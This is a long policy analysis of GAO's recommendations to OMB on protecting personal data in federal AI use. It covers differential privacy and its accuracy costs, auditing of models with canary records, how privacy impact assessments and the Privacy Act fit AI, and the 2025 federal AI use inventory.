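GAO's recommendation closely matches the problems its experts described but doesn't fully cover them, so OMB could carry out all of it and still leave parts of those problems unsolved. The recommendation asks for metrics but not for incentives to meet them, and for guidance on storing data but not on what to do about a model that has already learned from it. The experts also said agencies are unsure what kind of public engagement a PIA requires, while GAO asks OMB only to cover informing the public. The recommendation has no item for skills or scalability because GAO considered those fully addressed.

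GAO's first recommendation also came late, 87 days after the deadline for agencies to update their policies. An agency that met the deadline would have to reopen its policy to use any examples OMB provided.

The examples would still be useful. Agencies must periodically update their impact assessments for high-impact AI, and GAO notes that a list of risks could inform those assessments. Agencies must also send OMB a plan for complying with M-25-21 every two years, so the next plans are due in the fall of 2027. If OMB amended the memorandum to add the examples, its rules would require agencies to send new plans within 180 days.

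### Should the guidance be more specific?

There are reasonable arguments against more detailed guidance. AI changes quickly, and a list of approved tools or known attacks could be out of date within a year. Agencies might treat a list of ten risks as complete and stop looking for others. They also hold very different data, so a rule that suits hospital records may not suit patent applications. More guidance could also slow adoption. In M-25-21, OMB calls for "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy and responsible AI.

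GAO's expert panel provides some support for this position. GAO reports that the experts favored "technology-neutral rules," flexible privacy principles that would remain relevant as AI evolves and reduce delays in rulemaking. GAO nevertheless asks OMB for detail specific to AI, and the experts also wanted privacy laws to address AI explicitly. GAO doesn't discuss the tension between the panel's support for technology-neutral rules and its support for AI-specific laws, or report whether the same experts held both views.

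The two positions are compatible if OMB keeps its binding rules general and puts the details in examples that it can easily revise. For instance, OMB's instruction on the mosaic effect, which is to consider other available information before releasing data, doesn't depend on any technology and needs no amendment for AI. But an official who thinks of re-identification as matching birth dates and ZIP codes might release a collection of complaints after removing the names. One example of a language model identifying someone from a job description would correct that misunderstanding without any change to the rule.

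GAO's first recommendation fits this approach because GAO asks only for examples. Parts of the second go further. "Clear rules" for AI that agencies build themselves could conflict with technology neutrality if OMB tied them to current methods, and a list of recommended tools would need regular updates. GAO reduces the problem by letting OMB share information instead of issuing formal guidance, since privacy officials could revise a shared document more often than OMB revises a memorandum.

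OMB's own practice also weakens the objection to detail. M-25-21 already gives examples for every policy area that agencies must review except privacy, so OMB could add privacy examples without changing its approach.

Without central advice, each agency has to research the same risks separately. Large departments may manage this, but a small agency with a few privacy staff is less likely to keep up with research on membership inference. The 13 agencies that told GAO in 2022 that they lacked guidance or expertise on new technologies were all among the government's 24 largest. A shared list of risks would take little effort to produce and would spare agencies some of that work.

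The case for the second recommendation is stronger for some subjects than others. OMB could already explain how to cover AI in a privacy impact assessment or how to limit access to real records during testing, because both mainly involve applying existing duties. Standard privacy metrics are harder because researchers are still learning which tests detect which weaknesses. If OMB set a target too early, agencies might meet it while missing other ways their models could expose people's information.

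## Which technical tools could agencies use, and what do they cost?

Agencies can already publish statistics about people while strongly protecting their privacy, and they can keep many records out of AI models. It is much harder to train a language model on personal records with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Developers have done it, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show a substantial loss of accuracy.

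Five of the eight subjects in GAO's second recommendation are technical: protective tools, ways to separate sensitive data, audits of models that contain it, privacy metrics, and the trade-off between privacy and performance. GAO's experts named encryption, tokenization and differential privacy as useful tools but warned that none is reliable in every situation. Of the three, only differential privacy sets a provable limit on what a result can reveal about one person.

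### How differential privacy works

Suppose the Department of Education wants to publish the number of borrowers in each county who have a serious illness. If one borrower moves away, comparing the exact counts from before and after could reveal whether that person is ill, just as comparing averages could reveal a loan balance. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count.

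Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, give the standard definition. Let M be a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into a result, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

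Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the agency chooses. One person's data can raise or lower the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, because either dataset can be D₁.

Epsilon limits how much a published result can increase someone's confidence that a particular person is in the data. If an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain borrower is in the data, an epsilon of 0.1 lets the result multiply the odds by at most e^0.1, or 1.105, which raises the probability to 52.5%. The maximum is 73% at an epsilon of 1 and 99.97% at an epsilon of 8. A real attacker may learn much less than the maximum, but at an epsilon of 8 the guarantee provides very little protection.

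Differential privacy limits only what someone can learn from a borrower's own data. If the counts show that most former miners in a county have lung disease, an employer can guess that any former miner there has it, including one who never took out a loan. Differential privacy therefore doesn't stop a model from using general medical patterns to make predictions, such as predicting HIV from a low immune cell count.

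The Laplace mechanism is the usual method for counts. As NIST explains, adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the count's sensitivity. The agency adds random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale, b, is the sensitivity divided by epsilon (ε). The probability of publishing a value x is proportional to e^(−|x − count|/b). Changing the count by 1 changes that exponent by at most 1/b, which equals ε, so no result becomes more than e^ε times as likely.

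At an epsilon of 0.1, b is 10. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14, and stays within 30 of zero 95% of the time. A county with 40 sick borrowers could easily report 15 or 65, making the count useless for planning. A state with 40,000 would usually report between 39,970 and 40,030.

| Epsilon | Most an even suspicion can rise to | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% margin | Margin for a count of 40 | Margin for a count of 40,000 |
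|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 14.1 | ±30 | ±75% | ±0.07% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.4 | ±3 | ±7.5% | ±0.007% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.18 | ±0.4 | ±0.9% | ±0.001% |

The loss of accuracy therefore mainly affects small groups. In one Massachusetts census district that Near and Darais examined, the margin of error at an epsilon of 1 was larger than the number of American Indian residents. An agency can combine small counties or publish less often, but it then loses detail that those communities may need.

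How often the agency uses the data and what it counts as one person's data can also weaken the guarantee. Someone who sees twelve noisy versions of a count can average them and remove much of the noise, so the epsilons add up. Twelve monthly releases at 0.1 use a "privacy budget" of 1.2. If the department protects each loan payment separately at an epsilon of 0.1, a borrower with 120 payments could have a total epsilon of 12. Near and Darais consider protecting everything a person contributes the safest default.

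### What private training costs

Developers can apply the same idea to training a model. In ordinary training, each record changes the model's parameters, and an unusual record can change them a lot. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits the size of each record's change, then adds noise to the combined change from a large batch of records before updating the model. The software repeats this for every batch and tracks the total epsilon. The method's guarantee is slightly weaker because it includes a second number, δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the epsilon limit fails.

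Google used this method throughout the initial training of VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, at an epsilon of 2. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), each of the 100,000 updates combined about 518,000 passages of text, and the training ran on 2,048 chips. Google then tested the model on about a million training passages and detected no memorization, but it did detect some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

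VaultGemma answered 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. On easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. The gap was only three percentage points on questions about social situations, which depend less on specific facts. Some of the difference comes from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from private training. Google estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

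The guarantee is also narrower than it may seem, because it protects each passage of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than each person. Google included some documents up to seven times and treated the copies as separate, so a passage that appeared seven times could have a combined epsilon of 14.

Few agencies would train a language model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune an existing one on their own records, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured what privacy costs in that case. They fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on some of the same topics. Another model checked each claim against the original article. For AI topics that were too recent for the model's earlier training, these were the shares of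 correct claims:

- 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning
- 33.8% with private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 16
- 31.6% with private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 8
- 32.9% with no fine-tuning at all

At an epsilon of 8, the new articles did not measurably improve the model's accuracy. Human reviewers saw a larger difference in a small sample. Among the better articles, they found that the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's claims at an epsilon of 16.

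In a separate test, Ramesh and colleagues taught invented facts to a small older model. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At an epsilon of 13 or below, the model didn't learn even facts repeated that often.

A private model is designed not to retain rare facts, because a fact that appears in only one borrower's file is what the agency wants to protect. But the model tends to generate a false answer when it hasn't learned the correct one. An agency could miss this problem if it relied on perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. In the Wikipedia experiment, private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary model but produced more false claims.

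Private training works best for simple models and very large datasets, according to Near and Darais. A model that sorts a million claims into ten types relies on patterns that thousands of people share, so it could work despite the noise. The noise would be too much for a chat assistant that answers questions about individual files, so it would be better to keep those files in a database and let the assistant look them up.

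Private fine-tuning also protects only the records used in that step. If the vendor's original model had memorized someone's address from the web, adding noise during fine-tuning would not remove it.

### What the other tools protect

Most other tools cost less than private training because they control access to the data at one stage. They don't limit what a finished model reveals.

Tokenization replaces an identifier, such as a Social Security number, with a random stand-in and stores the key separately. (In language models, the word instead means splitting text into pieces.) A model trained on the stand-ins can't memorize the real numbers, and someone who steals the training file doesn't get them. But the rest of the file may still identify the borrower, as the experiments with masked interviews showed.

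Encryption protects records while an agency stores or sends them, but an ordinary model has to work on the decrypted text. GAO's experts also noted that encryption doesn't address risks such as inference. Differential privacy can't replace encryption because, as Near and Darais warn, a breach of the raw data nullifies any differential privacy guarantee for that dataset. Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson (2025) point out in *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* that if an organization encrypts data so that even its own staff can't read it, it may be unable to give people copies of their records.

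Segmentation comes closest to the separation of sensitive data that GAO wants. The department could keep diagnoses and payments in different databases and give the team building a model that predicts defaults access only to the payments. It would have to do this before training, and the model could still infer illness from the payments. GAO's experts suggested a related tool, labeling each record with the uses the person has agreed to. Software could then keep a record collected for one purpose out of a model built for another.

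With retrieval, an agency keeps records out of training and lets the model look them up when someone asks a question. If the system checks the employee's permissions before it searches, the model never receives files that the employee isn't allowed to see. Deleting a record also works normally, because the model wasn't trained on it. The system can still fail if the permissions are too broad or if a document contains hidden instructions from an attacker.

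Adding differential privacy to retrieval has so far reduced accuracy substantially. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports tests that added noise to the similarity scores retrieval systems use to choose documents. One 12-billion-parameter model answered 55% of questions correctly without the noise and 39% at an epsilon of 1. That was below its baseline of 46%, apparently its score with no retrieved documents. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% at an epsilon of 100, but the privacy guarantee at that level is practically meaningless.

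Synthetic data consists of records of invented people that follow the patterns in real records. An agency can give it to a vendor or use it to test software without handing over anyone's file. Near and Darais caution that synthetic records made without differential privacy can still reveal information about real people. Adding differential privacy brings back the problem of small counts. If the department divides 40,000 borrowers by 100 counties and ten illnesses, it gets 1,000 groups averaging 40 people each. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hide most of the relationship between place and illness that the synthetic data was meant to preserve.

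Unlearning is meant to remove data that should never have gone into a model, but approximate methods can fail and full retraining is expensive. An agency can reduce the cost by training its model on general material first and personal records last. It would then have to repeat only the last step to remove someone's records.

### Auditing a model without spreading the data

An auditor can avoid exposing real records by planting fake ones, known as canaries. Suppose an agency invents 256 borrowers with random account numbers, adds one to the training data and keeps the other 255 out. After training, the auditor ranks all 256 by how likely the model considers each one. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, use this measure of exposure:

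exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

The exposure is 8 if the planted borrower ranks first and 1 if it ranks 128th. An exposure of 1 is about what one would expect if the model had memorized nothing. A single planted record could rank first by luck, so the auditor should use many.

The auditor needs a membership inference test to measure how exposed real borrowers are. Canaries don't show this because invented records are more random than real ones. The agency could run the test on its own secure computers and give the auditor only the scores. Both tests require the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Marek and colleagues note that closed commercial models don't provide these in enough detail, so an agency that buys one would need a contract requiring the vendor to supply the probabilities or run the tests.

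GAO's experts also proposed shared testing facilities, like those the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security use. They cautioned that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually focuses on security and can miss subtler privacy problems.

An audit's result depends heavily on the attack used. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model at several levels of privacy and attacked it in different ways. They report the attacks' AUC, where 0.5 means random guessing.

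| Attack and fine-tuning data | No differential privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack, data unlike the model's original training text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Strong attack, data like the original training text | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Weaker attack, data unlike the original training text | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Weaker attack, data like the original training text | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

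An auditor who used only the weaker attack at an epsilon of 8 would have reported almost no leakage. The strong attack's score also depended on the fine-tuning method. On one conversation dataset at the same epsilon, it scored 0.69 when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and 0.98 when they retrained the model's last layer.

The strong attack's scores at an epsilon of 0.1 are suspiciously high. By the definition of differential privacy, no membership attack should average much above 0.525 at that level. The excess probably comes from the test rather than real leakage. For instance, the researchers may have reported the best of several attack settings. Even a careful benchmark can therefore overstate a risk or miss one.

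### Why there is no standard metric

The government would have trouble using epsilon as a standard metric because two vendors can report the same epsilon and offer different protection. One vendor may protect each person and the other each transaction, or they may use different values of delta. Most models also have no epsilon because their developers trained them without differential privacy.

Experts disagree about which values are acceptable. Near and Darais describe a consensus that 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many organizations use higher values. Google's next-word prediction models for phone keyboards range from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language, according to the specialist blog *Ted is writing things*. The Census Bureau reported 17.14 for its 2020 file on individuals, according to *Formally Private Case Studies*. Ten experts would probably give ten different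 answers on whether such high values protect people, according to the same blog, *Ted is writing things*.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the field has enough guidance on choosing epsilon and that critics should stop treating the choice as an obstacle. This may be true for a specialist who knows the data and the system, but a contracting officer comparing two bids still needs the guarantees reported in a common way. Specialists are working on this, and a 2026 proposal would replace epsilon in machine learning with a single number, μ, that describes more exactly how hard a membership attack would be.

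Measuring leakage by attacking the model avoids some of these problems and works on any model that provides the necessary output, but the score depends on the attack used. For now, OMB could ask agencies to report epsilon together with delta, the unit of protection and the attacks they tried. Privacy officials could then see when two figures are not comparable, although they would still not have a single score.

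### How much could OMB borrow from NIST?

NIST published the final version of its differential privacy guidelines, SP 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), on March 6, 2025, four weeks before OMB issued its AI memoranda. NIST intends the guidelines, which come with programming examples, to help agencies and nontechnical readers check vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. In the 2023 draft, NIST described the guidelines as a first step toward a standard and eventual certification.

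NIST's Privacy Framework is a broader, voluntary guide to managing privacy risk. The April 2025 draft of version 1.1 has a new section on AI, in which Anderson and colleagues list risks such as training on data collected without consent, inferring personal attributes and reconstructing training data. OMB could also use that list for GAO's first recommendation. NIST planned to publish the final version by the end of 2025, then promised it for 2026. It was still a draft on November 5, 2026, according to *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Centraleyes.

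NIST has also launched a testbed for privacy-enhancing technologies. For 2026 it planned a public registry of differential privacy deployments, examples of how to apply the new framework, and new material on data governance.

| Technical subject in GAO's recommendation | What OMB could point to | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protective tools | SP 800-226 and the testbed | Advice on which tool suits which use of AI |
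| Trade-offs with performance | SP 800-226, especially for statistics | Guidance on acceptable losses for language models |
| Separating sensitive data | The Privacy Framework and NIST's planned work on data governance | Instructions for storing AI training data |
| Auditing models | NIST's taxonomy of attacks | A procedure that protects records during the test |
| Privacy metrics | The advice in SP 800-226 on comparing guarantees | A standard measure and a threshold |

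OMB could therefore cover much of the first two subjects, and some of the third, by referring agencies to NIST's documents. It would have to explain when to use each one, for example by telling agencies to consult SP 800-226 before they publish statistics about small groups or accept a vendor's claim of differential privacy. A list of links would add little, since agencies can already find these documents. GAO described the Privacy Framework and still concluded that agencies needed more direction.

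Auditing and metrics need new work. OMB could start by advising agencies, as an interim measure, to plant fake records in the training data before training and to keep any tests on real records inside the agency. Both steps use existing methods, and agencies could adopt them before NIST settles on a standard metric.

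## Why do privacy impact assessments and the Privacy Act fit AI poorly?

Congress designed the Privacy Act and the privacy impact assessment (PIA) for agencies that gather known information for a stated purpose and keep it in a system they can describe. With AI, an agency can train a model on old records, rent a model from a vendor, or produce new information about people without collecting any. The existing rules are broad enough to cover many of these cases, but OMB has not explained how to apply them. OMB began considering changes to its PIA guidance in January 2024 but had announced no result two years later.

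### When an agency needs a PIA

The E-Government Act requires agencies to conduct a PIA when they develop or buy a system that handles identifiable information, or when they start an electronic collection that asks the same questions of ten or more members of the public.

M-03-22, the guidance OMB Director Bolten issued in 2003, adds nine examples of changes to an existing system that call for a new or updated PIA. They include applying new technology, merging databases, adding purchased data, making anonymous information identifiable, and adding sensitive details such as health records. An agency doesn't need a PIA for a national security system, for a system that covers only government staff and contractors, or for a minor change that creates no new privacy risk.

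Every PIA must cover the seven questions in the E-Government Act, but the depth varies. The agency may use a checklist for a routine database. For a major system, it should analyze the consequences of collecting the information, the alternatives, the safeguards for each alternative and the reasons for its choice.

An agency must publish the PIA after its internal review, if practicable, but neither the act nor M-03-22 sets a deadline. The agency may withhold material that could damage a "competitive business interest," so an AI vendor has grounds to ask the agency to leave out details of a model. The agency doesn't have to consult the public about a PIA, which may help explain the uncertainty over public engagement that GAO's panel described.

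Many agencies start privacy impact assessments (PIAs) too late to influence the design. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) notes that only six of 24 agencies in GAO's 2022 review reported always starting early enough. Outsiders can do little about it. EPIC has sued several agencies over missing PIAs, but courts have generally found that it lacks standing, the legal right to bring such a case.

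### Where AI strains the assessment

Suppose the Department of Education trains a model to predict defaults, using loan files it already holds. In a PIA, the agency must first state what information it will collect, which in this case is none. M-03-22 calls for an updated PIA when a changed process leads to significant new uses of information, so a careful official would probably write one. Another official could decide that training is just internal analysis, which the database's old PIA already covers. Both readings are possible because M-03-22 doesn't mention training.

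The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) wants PIAs to examine training data directly. It argues that developers often use enormous datasets that nobody has reviewed for privacy, then keep the data indefinitely to retrain their models. Under its proposal, an agency would have to explain how it had reduced the amount of data and what other AI systems it had considered.

An agency that buys a vendor's model may not know what the training data contained. EPIC argues that buying a model trained on personal information is itself a collection of that information and should require a PIA. This stretches the statute, because the agency receives the model, not the dataset, and whether the model "maintains" identifiable information depends on what it has memorized. EPIC has a stronger argument about what happens after the purchase, when the agency may send its own records to the vendor's servers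 and the vendor may mix them with commercial data. PIAs often don't name the vendor, so the public can't look up the vendor's security record.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a data policy nonprofit, proposes dividing the work according to what each side knows. In its hiring example, the developer tells the employer how it trained the tool and whether it will use the employer's data to improve it. The employer then tells applicants how the tool affects its decisions.

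A PIA must also state the intended use of the information, which is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot. If the PIA says only that the chatbot helps employees with their work, a borrower won't learn that employees use it to summarize letters about financial hardship. Even when a model has one fixed use, its effects can change as new data diverges from its training data. World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, cites this "data drift" as a reason to make assessment continuous. Drift is mainly a reliability problem, but it can also affect privacy. If it causes a fraud model to flag more honest people, investigators will read those people's files.

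One exception in M-03-22 has become more important since 2003. An agency needs a PIA if it systematically adds commercial or public data to its systems, but not for "merely querying such a source on an ad hoc basis using existing technology." At the time, such a query might have turned up an address. In experiments by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent with web search identified people from their anonymous posts for a few dollars each. An agency whose employees identified people this way, one at a time, could try to claim the exception.

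PIAs also fit AI output poorly because they describe the information an agency collects, while a model can infer information that nobody supplied. If the department stores a model's guess that a borrower is ill, the trigger for adding health information arguably applies. That argument is weaker if an employee reads the guess on a screen without saving it. CDT recommends that PIAs cover any output that could expose the information people put into a system.

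M-03-22 also defines identifiable information more narrowly than the E-Government Act does. The Act covers information from which someone could reasonably infer a person's identity "by either direct or indirect means." M-03-22 counts indirect identification only if the agency "intends to identify specific individuals" by combining the information with other data. An agency that trained a model on complaints without names, and did not intend to identify anyone, could conclude that it needed no PIA, even though language models can identify some people from such text. OMB could close this gap by using the Act's wording.

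### How the AI impact assessment differs

M-25-21's AI impact assessment covers some of what a PIA misses, including data quality and the effects of the AI's output. But it applies to different systems and doesn't replace the PIA.

| | Privacy impact assessment | AI impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | A statute, which only Congress can change | A memorandum, which OMB can replace |
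| What triggers it | Identifiable information about the public | High-impact AI, with or without personal information |
| What it covers | The information system or collection | The functions that rely on AI |
| Main subject | How the agency handles information | What the AI is for, how well it suits the task and whom it affects |
| Publication | Required if practicable | Not required |

A tool that summarizes tax records for background reading would normally need a PIA but no AI impact assessment, while the benefits agency's fraud model would need both. OMB applies M-25-21 to the functions that rely on AI "rather than to the entirety of an information system," so the AI assessment could describe the fraud score and leave the claims database to the PIA. If the agency wrote that PIA before it bought the model, both documents might omit how the model uses claimants' medical notes.

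### The revision that stalled

As President Biden's AI order required, OMB asked the public how to improve PIAs, publishing a request for information in the Federal Register (2024) on January 30, 2024. OMB asked about the risks of training, inference and AI-assisted re-identification, about consent, and about how to avoid duplicating the AI impact assessment. It also asked whether to update its guidance on purchased data, and quoted the exception for ad hoc queries. EPIC lawyer Jake Wiener called the effort "so long overdue" in a news story on the request, excerpted in EPIC's *NextGov* (2024).

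World Privacy Forum proposed that every PIA and system of records notice state whether the agency or its contractors use AI on the information, and that the agency revise the PIA before adding AI. CDT wanted agencies to check whether harmless-looking details, such as ZIP codes and screen names, could identify someone when combined. EPIC proposed regular testing and a common limit on acceptable risk, based on NIST's AI framework.

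CDT and EPIC asked for a central, searchable collection of PIAs. Agencies now publish them on separate websites, some of which are hard to search. CDT also wanted a standard format, plain-language summaries and continued access to PIAs for retired systems, since a breach or a past decision can still affect people after a system shuts down.

The groups differed on how far the duty should extend. EPIC asked OMB to require a PIA whenever an agency buys or uses AI. Future of Privacy Forum warned against burdening low-risk uses with full AI assessments and wanted agencies to analyze each risk only once. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which lets an organization build its assessment of effects on fundamental rights on its existing data protection assessment. EPIC's rule is easy to understand, but taken literally it would cover AI that handles no personal information, such as software that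 helps a planetary rover choose rocks. World Privacy Forum's version targets the problem better because it starts from systems that already process personal information.

These four comments came from nonprofit groups, so they contain little information about what the changes would cost agencies. They also aren't fully independent of GAO's findings, because Jeramie Scott, the contact for EPIC's comments, later sat on GAO's panel.

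In October 2024 OMB issued a second request, *Protecting Privacy When Federal Agencies Use Commercially Available Information*, on purchased data. The next month, OMB officials told GAO that they had reviewed the comments on PIAs but did not yet have a plan to issue new guidance. They first wanted to do more research and consult agencies further. By January 2026 OMB had given GAO no further update.

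President Trump revoked the Biden order that had started this work in January 2025, but OMB is still responsible for it. The E-Government Act separately requires OMB's director to develop policies and guidelines on PIAs, so OMB could resume the revision without a new order or law. M-25-21 already tells agencies to refer to relevant PIAs in their AI impact assessments, an idea that also appeared in the comments, though nothing shows that OMB took it from them.

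No revision had appeared by summer 2026. On July 28, GAO's Marisol Cruz Cain said that OMB was working on AI guidance but had not told GAO whether it would include the recommendations, according to MeriTalk. GAO recommended, among other things, advice on covering AI in privacy impact assessments.

### Can "routine use" let data flow into AI?

The Privacy Act's "routine use" provision, which worried GAO's panel, has a misleading name. A routine use is a disclosure outside the agency, not an everyday task within it, according to the Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026). It needs both a compatible purpose and a published notice that covers it, according to a federal appeals court decision on FindLaw.

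How much this limits AI depends on who trains the model. If the Department of Education's own staff train it, they don't need a routine use, because the act separately lets employees see records they need for their duties. The department would still have to consider the act's other rules, such as the limit on keeping unnecessary information.

If the department sends the files to a vendor, it needs an exception to the consent rule. Suppose an old notice allows disclosure to contractors that help the department manage loans. The department may have had a mailing company in mind, but the same words could cover a company that trains a model to predict defaults. A borrower who read the notice could not tell which kind of company would receive the files.

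Sending the files to another agency for an unrelated model would be harder to justify. If the second agency wanted to predict who might commit benefit fraud, the department would have to argue that this was compatible with managing student loans. If no published routine use covered the disclosure, the department would also have to announce one and allow 30 days for comment. The comment period is a weak check. World Privacy Forum found 487 documents in the *Federal Register* that mentioned the act in a single year, and it says most Privacy Act notices receive little or no public response.

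The panel's worry is therefore plausible, especially where old notices use broad language. EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974* says agencies have exploited routine uses to get around the limits on sharing. APDU calls the provision a "policy escape valve" but stresses that a published routine use also restricts what an agency may legally do. GAO cites no case in which an agency relied on a routine use to supply data to an AI system. OMB has some discretion over what qualifies, so without waiting for Congress it could advise agencies on when AI training is a compatible purpose.

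In explaining the worry, GAO mistakenly supports its sentence about routine use "exemptions" with a footnote on subsections (j) and (k) of the act, which are a different mechanism. Routine use, in subsection (b)(3), is an exception to the consent rule, and the rest of the act still applies to the records. Under (j) and (k), an agency can issue a rule that exempts a whole system of records from certain duties, such as letting people see their files. Law enforcement agencies can claim the broadest exemptions.

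Neither subsection (j) nor (k) of the Privacy Act lets an agency exempt a system from the ban on disclosure without consent, so the footnote can't support the panel's point. The subsections do let an agency exempt some investigative files from the rule that it keep only relevant and necessary information. The agency could then hold more data to train an AI model on, and the people in the files might have no right to check that data for errors.

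The definition of a "system of records" may be a more basic problem than either provision. The act's text, as posted on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website, refers to "a group of any records," which clearly fits the loan database. A model trained on that database has no separate record for each borrower, yet an employee might type in a name and get a fact from that person's file. The definition doesn't settle whether the model is a group of records. If it isn't, the borrower can correct the database but has no clear right to correct what the model learned from it.

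### What only Congress can change

OMB can interpret the Privacy Act and rewrite its guidance on privacy impact assessments, but it can't change the act's definitions or create a general privacy law. The United States regulates privacy mostly by sector. For example, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 protects medical data held by health care providers and insurers, but GAO notes that it doesn't explicitly address AI. GAO has also concluded that, because of advances in technology, parts of the Privacy Act and the E-Government Act no longer adequately protect all the personal information the government holds.

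GAO has twice asked Congress to consider related changes. In 2013, after studying companies that resell personal information, it suggested changes to consumer privacy law, but cautioned that limits on collecting and sharing data should not unduly reduce the benefits to industry and consumers. In November 2024, it suggested that Congress direct a federal body to issue government-wide guidance or regulations on protecting civil rights and civil liberties when agencies collect, share and use data. Congress had acted on neither suggestion by March 2026.

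Congress has also considered general privacy bills, including the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act in 2024, but passed neither. The country still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in July 2026, according to Cruz Cain.

Supporters argue that a single law would give people the same protection everywhere and close the gaps between sectors. Businesses generally want it to override differing state laws, while some states and privacy groups fear losing stronger protections. Lawmakers also disagree about whether individuals should be able to sue. Those in favor doubt that regulators can pursue every violation, while opponents expect costly litigation over minor ones. GAO's panel favored a comprehensive law that explicitly addresses AI, but warned that AI can change faster than Congress can legislate.

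A general law of this kind would help only indirectly with federal agencies' use of AI, because such bills mainly regulate companies. It could limit what data brokers collect and sell to the government, but Congress would have to amend the Privacy Act itself to change what counts as a system of records or a routine use. World Privacy Forum sponsored a 2021 report with draft language for a complete revision of the Act. Stricter limits on sharing would give people more control over their records but could also make it harder for agencies to compare records and catch fraud.

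## How are agencies using AI on personal data in the meantime?

Agencies use AI to scan faces, screen job applicants and look for fraud, but outsiders can rarely tell how agencies protect the data. The latest federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies have published no answers about safeguards for most of those marked high-impact. GAO's March report did not examine agencies' conduct, but other audits and news reports suggest that OMB could have prevented some of the problems with clearer rules. In other cases, agencies did not carry out duties that were already clear.

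### The federal AI inventory

OMB combines agencies' annual AI inventories into one and released the 2025 version in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), including projects still in development and some that agencies have ended. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%. Some of the increase comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it started including research projects, a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

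Agencies marked 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact, the category that triggers OMB's minimum practices. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party count based on OMB's data file, shows that the share varies widely between agencies.

| Agency | All reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
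| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

VA runs a large hospital system, so it probably has more AI that directly affects patients than HHS does. But HHS marked only two of all its AI uses as high-impact, although it reported 89 health and medical uses. The two departments may be applying the definition of "high-impact" differently.

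It is harder to find out how much of this AI handles personal data. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB asks agencies whether a use involves PII that they maintain, and requests a link to any public privacy impact assessment (PIA). Neither FedScoop nor AI Analytics gives a government-wide total for either answer, and the totals would be hard to interpret. An agency whose AI searches a data broker's files could answer "no" because it does not maintain them. A missing link could mean that the agency wrote no PIA, didn't need one or hasn't published it. As a rough guide, 763 uses, or 21%, fall under law enforcement, health, service delivery or benefits processing, where personal records are common.

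Agencies also give little information on safeguards. Of the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics counts 37 with a completed AI impact assessment, 91 with one in progress and 317 with no answer. Only 16 have an established appeal process. A missing answer doesn't prove a violation, since OMB requires these answers only for high-impact AI that is fully deployed. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for that smaller group lacked some required information.

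Neither count shows how many uses complied after the April 3, 2026 deadline. Brookings published its analysis only twelve days later, and OMB's file may not include corrections that agencies have since posted themselves. DHS, for example, filled in most of its missing answers in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Waivers are even harder to count, because OMB told each agency to post summaries on its own website and did not call for a combined public list.

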